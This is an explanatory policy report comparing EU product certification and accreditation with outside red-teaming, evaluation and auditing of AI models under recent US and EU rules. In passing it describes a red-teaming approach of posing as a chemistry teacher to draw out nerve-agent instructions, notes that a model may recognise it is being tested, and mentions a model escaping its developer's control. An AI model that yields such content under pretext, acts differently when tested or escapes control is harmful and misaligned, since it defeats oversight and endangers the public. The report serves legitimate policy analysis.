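# What product certification bodies teach about outsourcing AI safety assurance to vendors

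## How does independent product certification work, and what is its counterpart in AI?

In product certification, an independent body called a certifier examines a product, or the way a company makes it, and attests in writing that it meets stated requirements. Certifiers examine lifts, pressure vessels, medical implants, gas boilers and many other goods. European Union law requires a certifier's approval before some of these can be sold. Many certifiers are private companies, and the manufacturer picks one and pays its fees.

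AI developers have begun to buy a similar service. They hire outside organisations to attack their models, measure what the models can do and review their safety practices. Laws and public pledges from 2026 are beginning to rely on the results. Product certification has four decades of experience, some of it bad, with assessors paid by the companies they assess, and much of that experience may apply to AI.

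### The basic vocabulary

Product certification is a form of conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. The ISO/IEC 17000 series of international standards defines the terms. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, Germany's national accreditation body, explains them for AI systems. It first sorts assessments by who performs them. A boiler maker that tests its own boilers performs a first-party assessment. A housing company that examines a boiler before ordering two thousand of them performs a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A body that neither makes nor buys the boiler performs a third-party assessment.

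A testing laboratory measures a property, such as the carbon monoxide in a boiler's flue gas, and reports the result. An inspector examines an item or a file and judges whether it meets the requirements, which usually takes more professional judgement than reading an instrument. A certifier uses tests, inspections and audits to decide whether the product as a whole passes, and issues a certificate if it does. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, as Kuch and Kirmes present them, only an accredited third party may certify a product, though its manufacturer can declare that it complies.

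National accreditation bodies assess certifiers and laboratories, but do not approve products themselves. Accreditation formally recognises that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work, which might include gas boilers but exclude lifts.

A notified body is a certifier or laboratory that an EU member state has designated to carry out the assessments EU product law requires. It is called "notified" because the member state notifies the European Commission and the other member states of its choice.

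### A gas boiler's route to the kitchen wall

*Regulation (EU) 2016/426* (2016) governs appliances that burn gas, such as cookers and domestic boilers. Its annex of essential requirements is short and general. It includes these requirements, none of which contains a number: a boiler must burn stably, it must not leak gas at a dangerous rate or produce dangerous concentrations of carbon monoxide in normal use, and the failure of a safety device must not create an unsafe situation.

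The numbers are in harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by the European standards organisations CEN and Cenelec. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of a boiler standard, the authorities must presume that a boiler built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but it must then describe its own solution, and the notified body must check that solution directly against the law.

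Next the manufacturer applies to a single notified body of its choice, which may be in any member state, and declares in writing that it has lodged the same application with no other. The notified body serves both the manufacturer and the public. EUR-Lex's *Appliances burning gaseous fuels*, the EU's plain-language summary of the rules, defines its work as "a service offered to manufacturers in the public interest". The regulation forbids notified bodies to tie the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments or their results, but the bodies' own income still comes from the manufacturers that apply to them.

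The notified body then carries out a type examination, in which it reviews the technical file, including drawings, risk analysis and test reports, and tests a specimen that represents the planned production. If the design passes, the body issues a certificate valid for at most ten years. Otherwise it must refuse, give the applicant detailed reasons, and tell the other notified bodies. The full evaluation report stays private unless the manufacturer agrees to release it, though the authorities can obtain it. The same body must approve any later design change that may affect compliance.

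A certified design does not yet allow sale, because the factory might build something else. For boilers made in series the manufacturer therefore adds one of four production checks, again of its own choosing and at its own expense:

- a notified body takes samples of finished boilers at the factory at least once a year and tests them;
- a notified body approves the quality system that governs production, and audits it at least once every two years;
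- a notified body approves and audits a quality system that covers only final inspection and testing;
- a notified body tests finished boilers against the approved design, either every one or a random sample from each lot.

The manufacturer may use a different notified body for this stage. An auditing body may also turn up unannounced.

After these checks, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the boiler's compliance. It also applies the CE marking, which indicates conformity with EU product law, and puts beside it the identification number of the notified body that took part in the production checks. Importers must ensure that the assessment took place, and distributors must check that the marking and instructions are present. Member states may not then bar the boiler on grounds that the regulation covers.

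Once the boiler is on sale, national authorities take over by checking products on the market, which is called market surveillance. An authority with good reason to suspect a danger must evaluate the boiler. It can order the manufacturer to correct the boiler, withdraw it from shops or recall it from homes, even if the boiler complies with every rule but is still dangerous. If another member state or the Commission objects to a national ban, the Commission decides who is right. Public budgets bear most of the cost of this stage, although the Commission's draft of a new law included a surveillance fee, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Authorities check few products, examining 102 per million inhabitants in 2024, according to Ashton's *European product act*, a European Parliament briefing of June 2026.

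Several institutions can therefore take an approval away, each with different powers. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate it issued, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw it when a manufacturer fails to correct a fault. The surveillance authority can take the boiler off the market, but leaves the certificate to the notified body. The member state that designated the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw that designation. The Commission can investigate a notified body that it doubts and formally ask the member state to act, but under the European Union's gas regulation it cannot withdraw the designation on its own.

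### What the CE marking leaves unchecked

Most products that carry the CE marking get less scrutiny than a boiler. EU law defines a set of assessment procedures, called modules, lettered A to H, and the law for each sector lists which modules a manufacturer may use for which product. CECheck's *Conformity assessment modules* explains that the lowest-risk categories allow only module A, in which the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares the result. An ordinary electric kettle is sold on this basis. The CE marking can therefore mean either that a third party examined the product or only that the manufacturer declared it compliant. A number beside the marking indicates that a third party was involved, but few shoppers know to look for it.

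Even where a notified body takes part, it may never examine the particular boiler a buyer receives. The boiler's type certificate covers a design that the body tested on one or a few specimens, and the manufacturer can then produce boilers under it for up to ten years. If the manufacturer chose the quality-system route, the notified body examines procedures and records in the factory and may test few finished boilers or none. An assessor sees every boiler only if the manufacturer chooses to have every unit tested, or if it makes boilers singly or in small numbers and has each one verified.

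The approval also covers only appliances that are "normally used", a phrase that recurs throughout the regulation. For a boiler, this means that it is correctly installed, regularly serviced and run on gas of ordinary quality. The approval does not cover a boiler badly installed in an unventilated cupboard. Member states may regulate installers and periodic inspections themselves, and the regulation's preamble describes such rules as essential to preventing carbon monoxide poisoning.

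### Why governments built the system this way

*The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, calls the earlier method the "Old Approach". European legislators tried to write detailed technical specifications for each product into law. Until the mid-1980s every member state had to agree to each text, and progress was very slow. Meanwhile national rules differed, so a manufacturer selling in several countries could need separate approval in each.

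On 7 May 1985 the member states' ministers adopted a resolution on what became known as the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential requirements, standards organisations would supply the technical detail, and products that met the standards would be presumed to comply with the law. A companion policy, the Global Approach, extended the method to testing and certification. Each task went to whoever was judged to know most about it. In the preamble to the gas regulation, legislators reason that the manufacturer, with its detailed knowledge of design and production, "is best placed to carry out the conformity assessment procedure". A ministry that wanted to approve products itself would need combustion engineers and a laboratory for boilers, and different engineers and another laboratory for lifts.

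The New Legislative Framework of 2008 tightened this arrangement. Ashton describes its two founding acts, which the EU adopted on the same day. One contains model provisions for reuse in each sector's law, including the modules and the requirements for notified bodies. The other set common rules for accreditation, as a public task outside commercial competition. It also covered market surveillance until 2019, when the EU adopted a separate regulation for it.

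Legislators rewrote the gas appliance rules in 2016 to fit the framework, partly because, as they wrote in the preamble, the old criteria for notified bodies "are not sufficient to ensure a uniformly high level of performance". Manufacturers could already choose among assessors across the whole Union. The new rules set more compulsory requirements for notified bodies and made accreditation the preferred way to prove that a body meets them. This order of events matters for anyone designing an AI scheme, because the market in assessors existed years before there were common rules on their quality.

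The system's clearest achievement is the single market, in which a boiler certified by one notified body can be sold in every member state. Accreditation extends some of this benefit beyond Europe. Kuch and Kirmes point out that it helps World Trade Organization members accept one another's results and spares companies a second round of costly assessment. But Ashton cites a 2025 European Investment Bank survey in which 62% of firms still called the EU market for their main product fragmented, though that answer also reflects differences in consumer protection law.

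The system has also let people with technical knowledge make the technical decisions, at little cost to the taxpayer. The only evidence in the gas regulation that this has made products safer is the legislators' own statement that the basic principles "have worked well in that sector". That is weak evidence, since it comes from the institutions that designed the system.

The New Approach has a mixed record on speed. It was much faster than the Old Approach because engineers could revise a standard without waiting for a new law. But writing a standard now takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four years. Legislators have also created ways to act without waiting for the usual process. Ashton describes a June 2026 deal that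 lets the Commission, as a last resort, adopt its own technical specifications when the standards organisations fail to deliver. Another recent change, according to EUR-Lex, is that when the EU has formally activated its emergency procedures, a member state may temporarily authorise particular gas appliances that have not gone through the normal assessment.

Taking six years to develop a standard may be tolerable for boilers, because the physics involved doesn't change. At that pace, a standard that engineers began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be ready in late 2028.

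### The counterpart in AI

One of the three main kinds of outside work on AI systems is red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully or to break its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. A red-teamer might pose as a chemistry teacher and try to coax instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot over a long conversation. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because a more patient or inventive attacker might still get through.

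An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, an assessor might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it can exploit without help. Evaluations are the closest counterpart in AI to the work of a testing laboratory.

An audit is a review of whether a company's practices and claims meet stated criteria, and it draws on records, staff and systems as well as tests. An auditor might check whether a developer's procedures satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, much as a notified body checks a boiler factory's quality system. In this report, an AI assessor is any organisation outside the developer that does one or more of these jobs, paid or unpaid.

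Kuch and Kirmes think these assessors can take over most of the existing product certification system. They wrote while a companion standard for bodies that audit AI management systems was still in draft. They match each part of an AI system to an existing kind of assessment. An auditor can examine the organisation, inspectors and laboratories can examine the training data and the model, and a certifier can combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. They see no need for new standards on how certifiers should work. As employees of an accreditation body, they have a professional stake in that conclusion, but they are open about what is missing.

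AI certification mainly lacks agreed ways to measure what it would certify. A laboratory cannot assess a model's "robustness" or "bias" until experts agree on a quantity that expresses it, a reproducible method for measuring it and a pass threshold. All of these exist for carbon monoxide in flue gas, but Kuch and Kirmes found them largely lacking for AI models. They warn against substituting developers' own test tools, since an assessor needs methods that give comparable results across many different systems. Measurement is hardest for complex models such as deep neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict from their design. For these models, they recommend indirect assessment through the company's management system and monitoring in use, and they call certificates for such management systems "the only trust anchor available".

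Under the gas regulation, a boiler manufacturer can rely on an approved quality system only after a notified body has examined and tested the design. Auditors then check whether the factory keeps building that design. With AI, there is no approved design behind a developer's management-system certificate. The certificate may provide useful evidence that the company follows orderly procedures, but it leaves open whether the resulting model is safe.

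The table sets the roles from the boiler's journey beside their nearest equivalents in AI.

| Role in product certification | Nearest AI actor | Is the role filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator that sets the essential requirements | Legislators, through the EU AI Act and other laws; elsewhere, companies through their own pledges | Partly |
| Standards organisation that supplies methods and limits | The same organisations, with a standard for management systems | Mostly empty for the properties of models |
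| Manufacturer that declares conformity | AI developer | Yes |
| Testing laboratory | AI assessors that run evaluations; red-teamers do related work | Yes, but without agreed methods |
| Notified body that can refuse or withdraw a certificate | Notified bodies, for some high-risk systems under the AI Act | Empty for general-purpose models |
| Accreditation body | Existing national bodies, for certifiers of AI management systems | Mostly empty for red-teaming and model evaluation |
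| Market surveillance authority | Public authorities with powers under the AI Act | Partly; a voluntary pledge creates no such authority |

The gap in the notified body's row means that an AI assessor's findings do not by themselves block a release. A boiler maker whose design fails the type examination gets no certificate and may not sell the boiler anywhere in the Union. When a developer hires an AI assessor to examine a general-purpose model, the assessor usually produces a report. Unless a law or a contract attaches consequences to that report, the developer can disagree with it and release the model anyway.

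## Who assesses AI models from outside, and what do laws and pledges require?

At the end of 2026, the outside organisations that assess AI models range from donor-funded research groups to accounting firms. Developers are mostly free to choose their assessor, and until recently they could also decline outside assessment altogether. Several rules from 2025 and 2026 limit these choices, but only the EU's rules for certain high-risk systems let an assessor block a sale.

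### Who does the work, and who pays for it

METR is a non-profit research group in California funded by donations. It measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can finish without help, and publishes the results. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI supplied the model's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review and approve the report before publication.

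Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, sells its evaluations to AI developers. It specialises in testing models' hacking ability, which it does by building simulated computer networks and measuring how far a model can break into them. The developer usually publishes a summary in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release, and decides how much of the full report outsiders see.

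Some security companies sell both testing of AI systems and products that protect them. Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes for breaking a model's safeguards, and sells software that filters out such attacks. HiddenLayer offers red-teaming and tools that protect a customer's models. Many of their customers build products on another company's model, so the tester often works on the finished application, through the same interface as its users. The customer gets a list of successful attacks with suggested fixes, some of which the tester also sells.

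Accounting and certification firms examine the company more than the model. Schellman, an American accounting and certification firm, certified Anthropic's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Some campaigners want this branch of the market to grow. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to the accounting firms that stake their reputations on each signature when they check large companies' books. Its example of Arthur Andersen is also a warning, because the firm collapsed after signing off the accounts of Enron, the fraudulent energy company, but only after investors had relied on them.

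Government-funded institutes test AI models in Britain, through the AI Security Institute, and in the United States, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (CGTN, 2026). The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. A presidential order in June created a 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine the models most capable of cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

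For all these assessors, the value of a finding depends heavily on access. A tester who uses an ordinary chat window mostly measures the safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them. To measure that knowledge, the tester needs a version with the refusals removed. The model's written reasoning can also help the tester judge whether it recognised that it was being tested. An auditor of procedures needs documents and interviews instead, and may never use the model. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer decides which of these to provide.

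### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text commits companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to four layers of control:

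- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
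- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and oversees the repairs.

The Accord is more like financial auditing than the type examination of a boiler. Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The Accord's external auditor judges whether the company's own controls operate, so a developer could pass with controls that work as designed but set too low a standard. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover either an accounting firm that reads procedures or a laboratory that tests models, and these would produce very different evidence.

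The Accord creates no legal duty. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

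The signatories set no dates in September, but they agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, because each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

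Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that its controls must meet, and it writes those standards itself. By New Year the public may be able to check whether six contracts exist, but the dates don't show whether an audit has found anything.

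### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

California and New York already required large developers to publish safety documents. Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new element as independent verification of what developers say about themselves. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

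The audit duty falls on few companies. A developer must have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and must have earned, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

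- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

From 1 January 2028 such a developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it assesses and limits these risks. From the same date, or 90 days after it first becomes large enough, it must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which contains the framework, the reports that accompany each new model and the ban on misleading safety statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit does not cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety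 Law*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act.

The auditor needs no licence or accreditation. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore bring in the engineers it lacks. The Act also bars financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result.

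The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to argue for the right to do so. The auditor's main task, checking whether the company followed its own framework, may not require testing.

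The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact material on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The gas regulation requires far less openness about a boiler's evaluation report. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so Illinois shares a weakness with the Accord.

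Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, which the Act caps at $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. For any company large enough to need the audit, the penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

The Act does not tie a model's release to the audit's result. A damning report could lead to a penalty, because breaking the framework is a violation, but the model would stay available. The Act's only bar on deployment is that, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

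Illinois also does not require anyone outside the company to evaluate the models. Developers must describe in their framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could lawfully report that none did, and an auditor could confirm that statement as accurate.

A federal law could displace much of this. If federal rules are at least as strict, the state agency must designate them, and a developer may then comply with those instead. The federal rules must require independent audits, so a voluntary pledge like the Accord probably wouldn't qualify.

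### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and both regulate AI assessors more than AI developers. Descriptions of earlier drafts still circulate, such as the introduction to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which mentions a new state commission. The enacted text on the same page gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

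SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish how an AI auditor can apply for it, the criteria for granting it and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measurements, whether it has the technical staff, and how it manages conflicts of interest. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Of the American rules here, this comes closest to the designation of notified bodies, because a public authority assesses the auditors.

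Unlike a boiler maker, a Californian developer does not have to use one of these organisations. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire one, or to undergo an audit, to develop or deploy a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit by a designated organisation, partly because a court may treat an audit done to the law's standards as relevant evidence if someone sues.

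As written, AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency that runs the register does not check an auditor's competence when it registers, and the register must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement. The agency can, however, investigate complaints and remove auditors that break the rules.

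The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that red-teams a chatbot for its maker's own information, or measures a model's hacking skill for a system card, would ordinarily fall outside this definition and would not need to register. Transparency Coalition therefore reads the ban too broadly when it takes it to cover AI audits in general.

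Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must document the basis for its results and describe the audit's limitations, including matters the auditor did not assess and material gaps in its access. An auditor that received only documents would have to disclose that. Licensed accountants satisfy these reporting rules, and the law's independence rules, by following their own profession's standards, which makes it easier for accounting firms than for laboratories to enter this work.

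California has regulated AI auditing before requiring anyone to buy an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's compulsory audit has no counterpart in Californian or New York law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the California and Illinois laws as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. California avoids Europe's sequence, in which the market came first and common rules followed. Illinois does not, because its first compulsory audits may begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before the register opens.

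Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797 became law on 8 April 2026 and took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). It directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine existing standards, the practice of other states and the cost of a system of independent verification organisations. The commission was to consider licensing these organisations only if it recommended such a system. A companion act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, required the commission to report by 1 November 2026. Neither act gives developers or assessors new duties.

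### The EU's notified bodies for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with a particular high-risk use and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Only the rules for high-risk systems provide for notified bodies, and most providers of those systems are not required to use one.

When AI performs a safety function in a product that already needs third-party assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements. For example, if a manufacturer used AI to shut off the gas in a boiler when combustion became dangerous, the notified body that examines the boiler would also check the AI against the Act. The same applies to medical devices and lifts.

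The Act also lists uses that are high-risk in their own right, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and biometric identification. For nearly all of these uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares the result, as the maker of an electric kettle does. The exception is biometric systems, whose provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, usually one the provider chooses, must assess the system. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

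For a biometric system, the notified body reviews the provider's quality system and technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. As a last resort, it can make a reasoned request that requires the provider to give it access to the trained model, including its parameters. No American law described here gives an assessor such an explicit right. If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and the provider may not sell the system.

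None of this applies yet. The rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the harmonised standards were late. A recruitment system that goes on sale in early 2027 therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, not even by its own provider.

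### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models never go to a notified body. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, but the Act leaves open who performs the evaluation.

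The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the Act's duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta, which later joined the White House Accord, refused to sign.

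Under the safety chapter, a signatory must test its model for each systemic risk and also have qualified independent external evaluators do so. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which means roughly that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would raise the risk. Minor updates therefore don't need a full review, but the developer makes the comparison. A signatory may also go ahead without the evaluation if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the added uncertainty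 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable in a young market, but it loosens the requirement when assessors are scarce, whereas a boiler maker that cannot find a notified body has to wait.

The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a report on the model's risks. The public gets at most a summary. An external evaluator cannot delay a release, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator's findings could give the Commission grounds to act, which a report under the Accord could not do by itself.

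The table compares the rules by who controls the assessment and what can follow from it.

| Rule | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? | Can the assessor stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (auditor hired by 31 December 2026) | The company | The company | The company's board committee | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer | The developer in full; state officials and the public with redactions | No, though breaking the framework can bring a penalty |
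| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | No rule | No |
| California AB 1405 (register from 2029) | The audited company, from the register | Normally the audited company | The audited company | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | No scheme yet | No scheme yet | No scheme yet | No |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider, except for police, immigration and asylum uses | The provider | The provider; authorities learn of refusals | Yes, by refusing the certificate |
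| EU Code of Practice, external evaluators | The developer | Left open | The AI Office; the public at most a summary | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

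## Can accreditation show that an AI testing firm is competent?

Illinois will soon require audits by firms that nobody has licensed, and California has yet to publish its criteria for AI auditors. The EU already checks its assessors through accreditation, in which a national body watches a certifier's or laboratory's staff at work. Accreditation is good evidence that a laboratory is competent to measure carbon monoxide. It could currently show that a firm that red-teams AI models works in an orderly way and runs certain fixed tests correctly, but not that the firm is good at finding weaknesses.

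### How the accreditation chain works

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body or, where that makes no economic sense, to rely on another state's. The body acts with public authority and may not make a profit. It may not sell testing, certification or advice, or own shares in the organisations it assesses.

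Accreditation bodies also may not compete with one another. A boiler manufacturer can choose a notified body anywhere in the European Union, but a German laboratory must normally apply to the German accreditation body. It may apply to another country's body only if Germany has none, or if the German body does not accredit that kind of work or has not passed an evaluation for it.

The applicant first lists the tasks it wants to be accredited for. Assessors read its procedures and records, interview its staff and watch some of the work, such as an analyst testing a sample or an auditor visiting a factory. People at the accreditation body who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation.

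An accreditation certificate covers only the tests listed in its scope. CNAS's *Accredited Testing Scope* (2025), which China's accreditation service issued to a University of Macau laboratory, runs to 37 pages. Its first entry is sulphur dioxide in traditional Chinese medicine, measured by the method in the 2025 Chinese Pharmacopoeia. The certificate took effect in September 2025 and expires in May 2029.

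Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, an accreditation body must fully reassess an accredited laboratory within five years and visit it at least every two years in between. If the laboratory loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations, the accreditation body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The laboratory can appeal.

Accreditation bodies from different countries check one another through peer evaluation. In 2016 they carried out 19 evaluations, which took 1,138 working days and produced 135 findings that required correction, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2017). The European association of accreditation bodies suspended one member in July 2014 and reinstated it at the end of that year. The evaluators do find faults, but they are colleagues who will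 later be evaluated in turn, and the figures don't measure what they miss.

Notified bodies do not always need accreditation. A member state may designate an unaccredited body if it sends the Commission and the other states evidence of the body's competence. The share of designations backed by accreditation rose from 48.4% at the end of 2009 to 82.6% by November 2017.

### What the standards for laboratories and certifiers demand

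ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to use methods that have been validated, meaning that experiments have shown they measure what they should. To validate a method for measuring sulphur dioxide in dried herbs, for example, a chemist might add a known amount of sulphur dioxide to a clean sample and check how much the method recovers. A laboratory that adopts a published method must still verify that its own staff can perform it.

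The laboratory must also estimate its measurement uncertainty. If it finds 140 milligrams, give or take 15, the herbs may be over the limit, and the laboratory needs a rule for reporting such a case. It must keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work, and its instruments must be traceable to recognised reference values through a series of calibrations.

Finally, it must compare its results with those of other laboratories, where such comparisons are available. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories without telling them the right answer. It then scores each result:

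z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation set for the test

In a proficiency test, a laboratory that reports 200 when the reference value is 150 and the standard deviation is 15 has a z-score of about 3.3. By convention, a score beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and one between 2 and 3 is a warning. A laboratory with perfect paperwork can still fail, so this test is the part of the accreditation system closest to a direct check of skill. Running these tests takes a separate industry, in which the Commission counted 176 accredited providers in 2016, alongside 18,625 accreditations for testing.

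ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, requires a certifier to work from a scheme that states the requirements, the method of assessment and any later surveillance. Any laboratory whose tests the certifier relies on must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. The decision to certify a product must be made by someone who did not evaluate it. The standard also has rules on impartiality, which matters as much as competence when the client pays the certifier.

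### How joint inspections repaired the oversight of notified bodies

In 2010 French authorities recalled breast implants that the company PIP had fraudulently filled with industrial silicone. PIP had told its notified body that it used medical-grade gel. The scandal drew attention to how governments supervised notified bodies. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) describes wide differences in how strictly member states designated and monitored these bodies, and in how thoroughly the bodies examined products.

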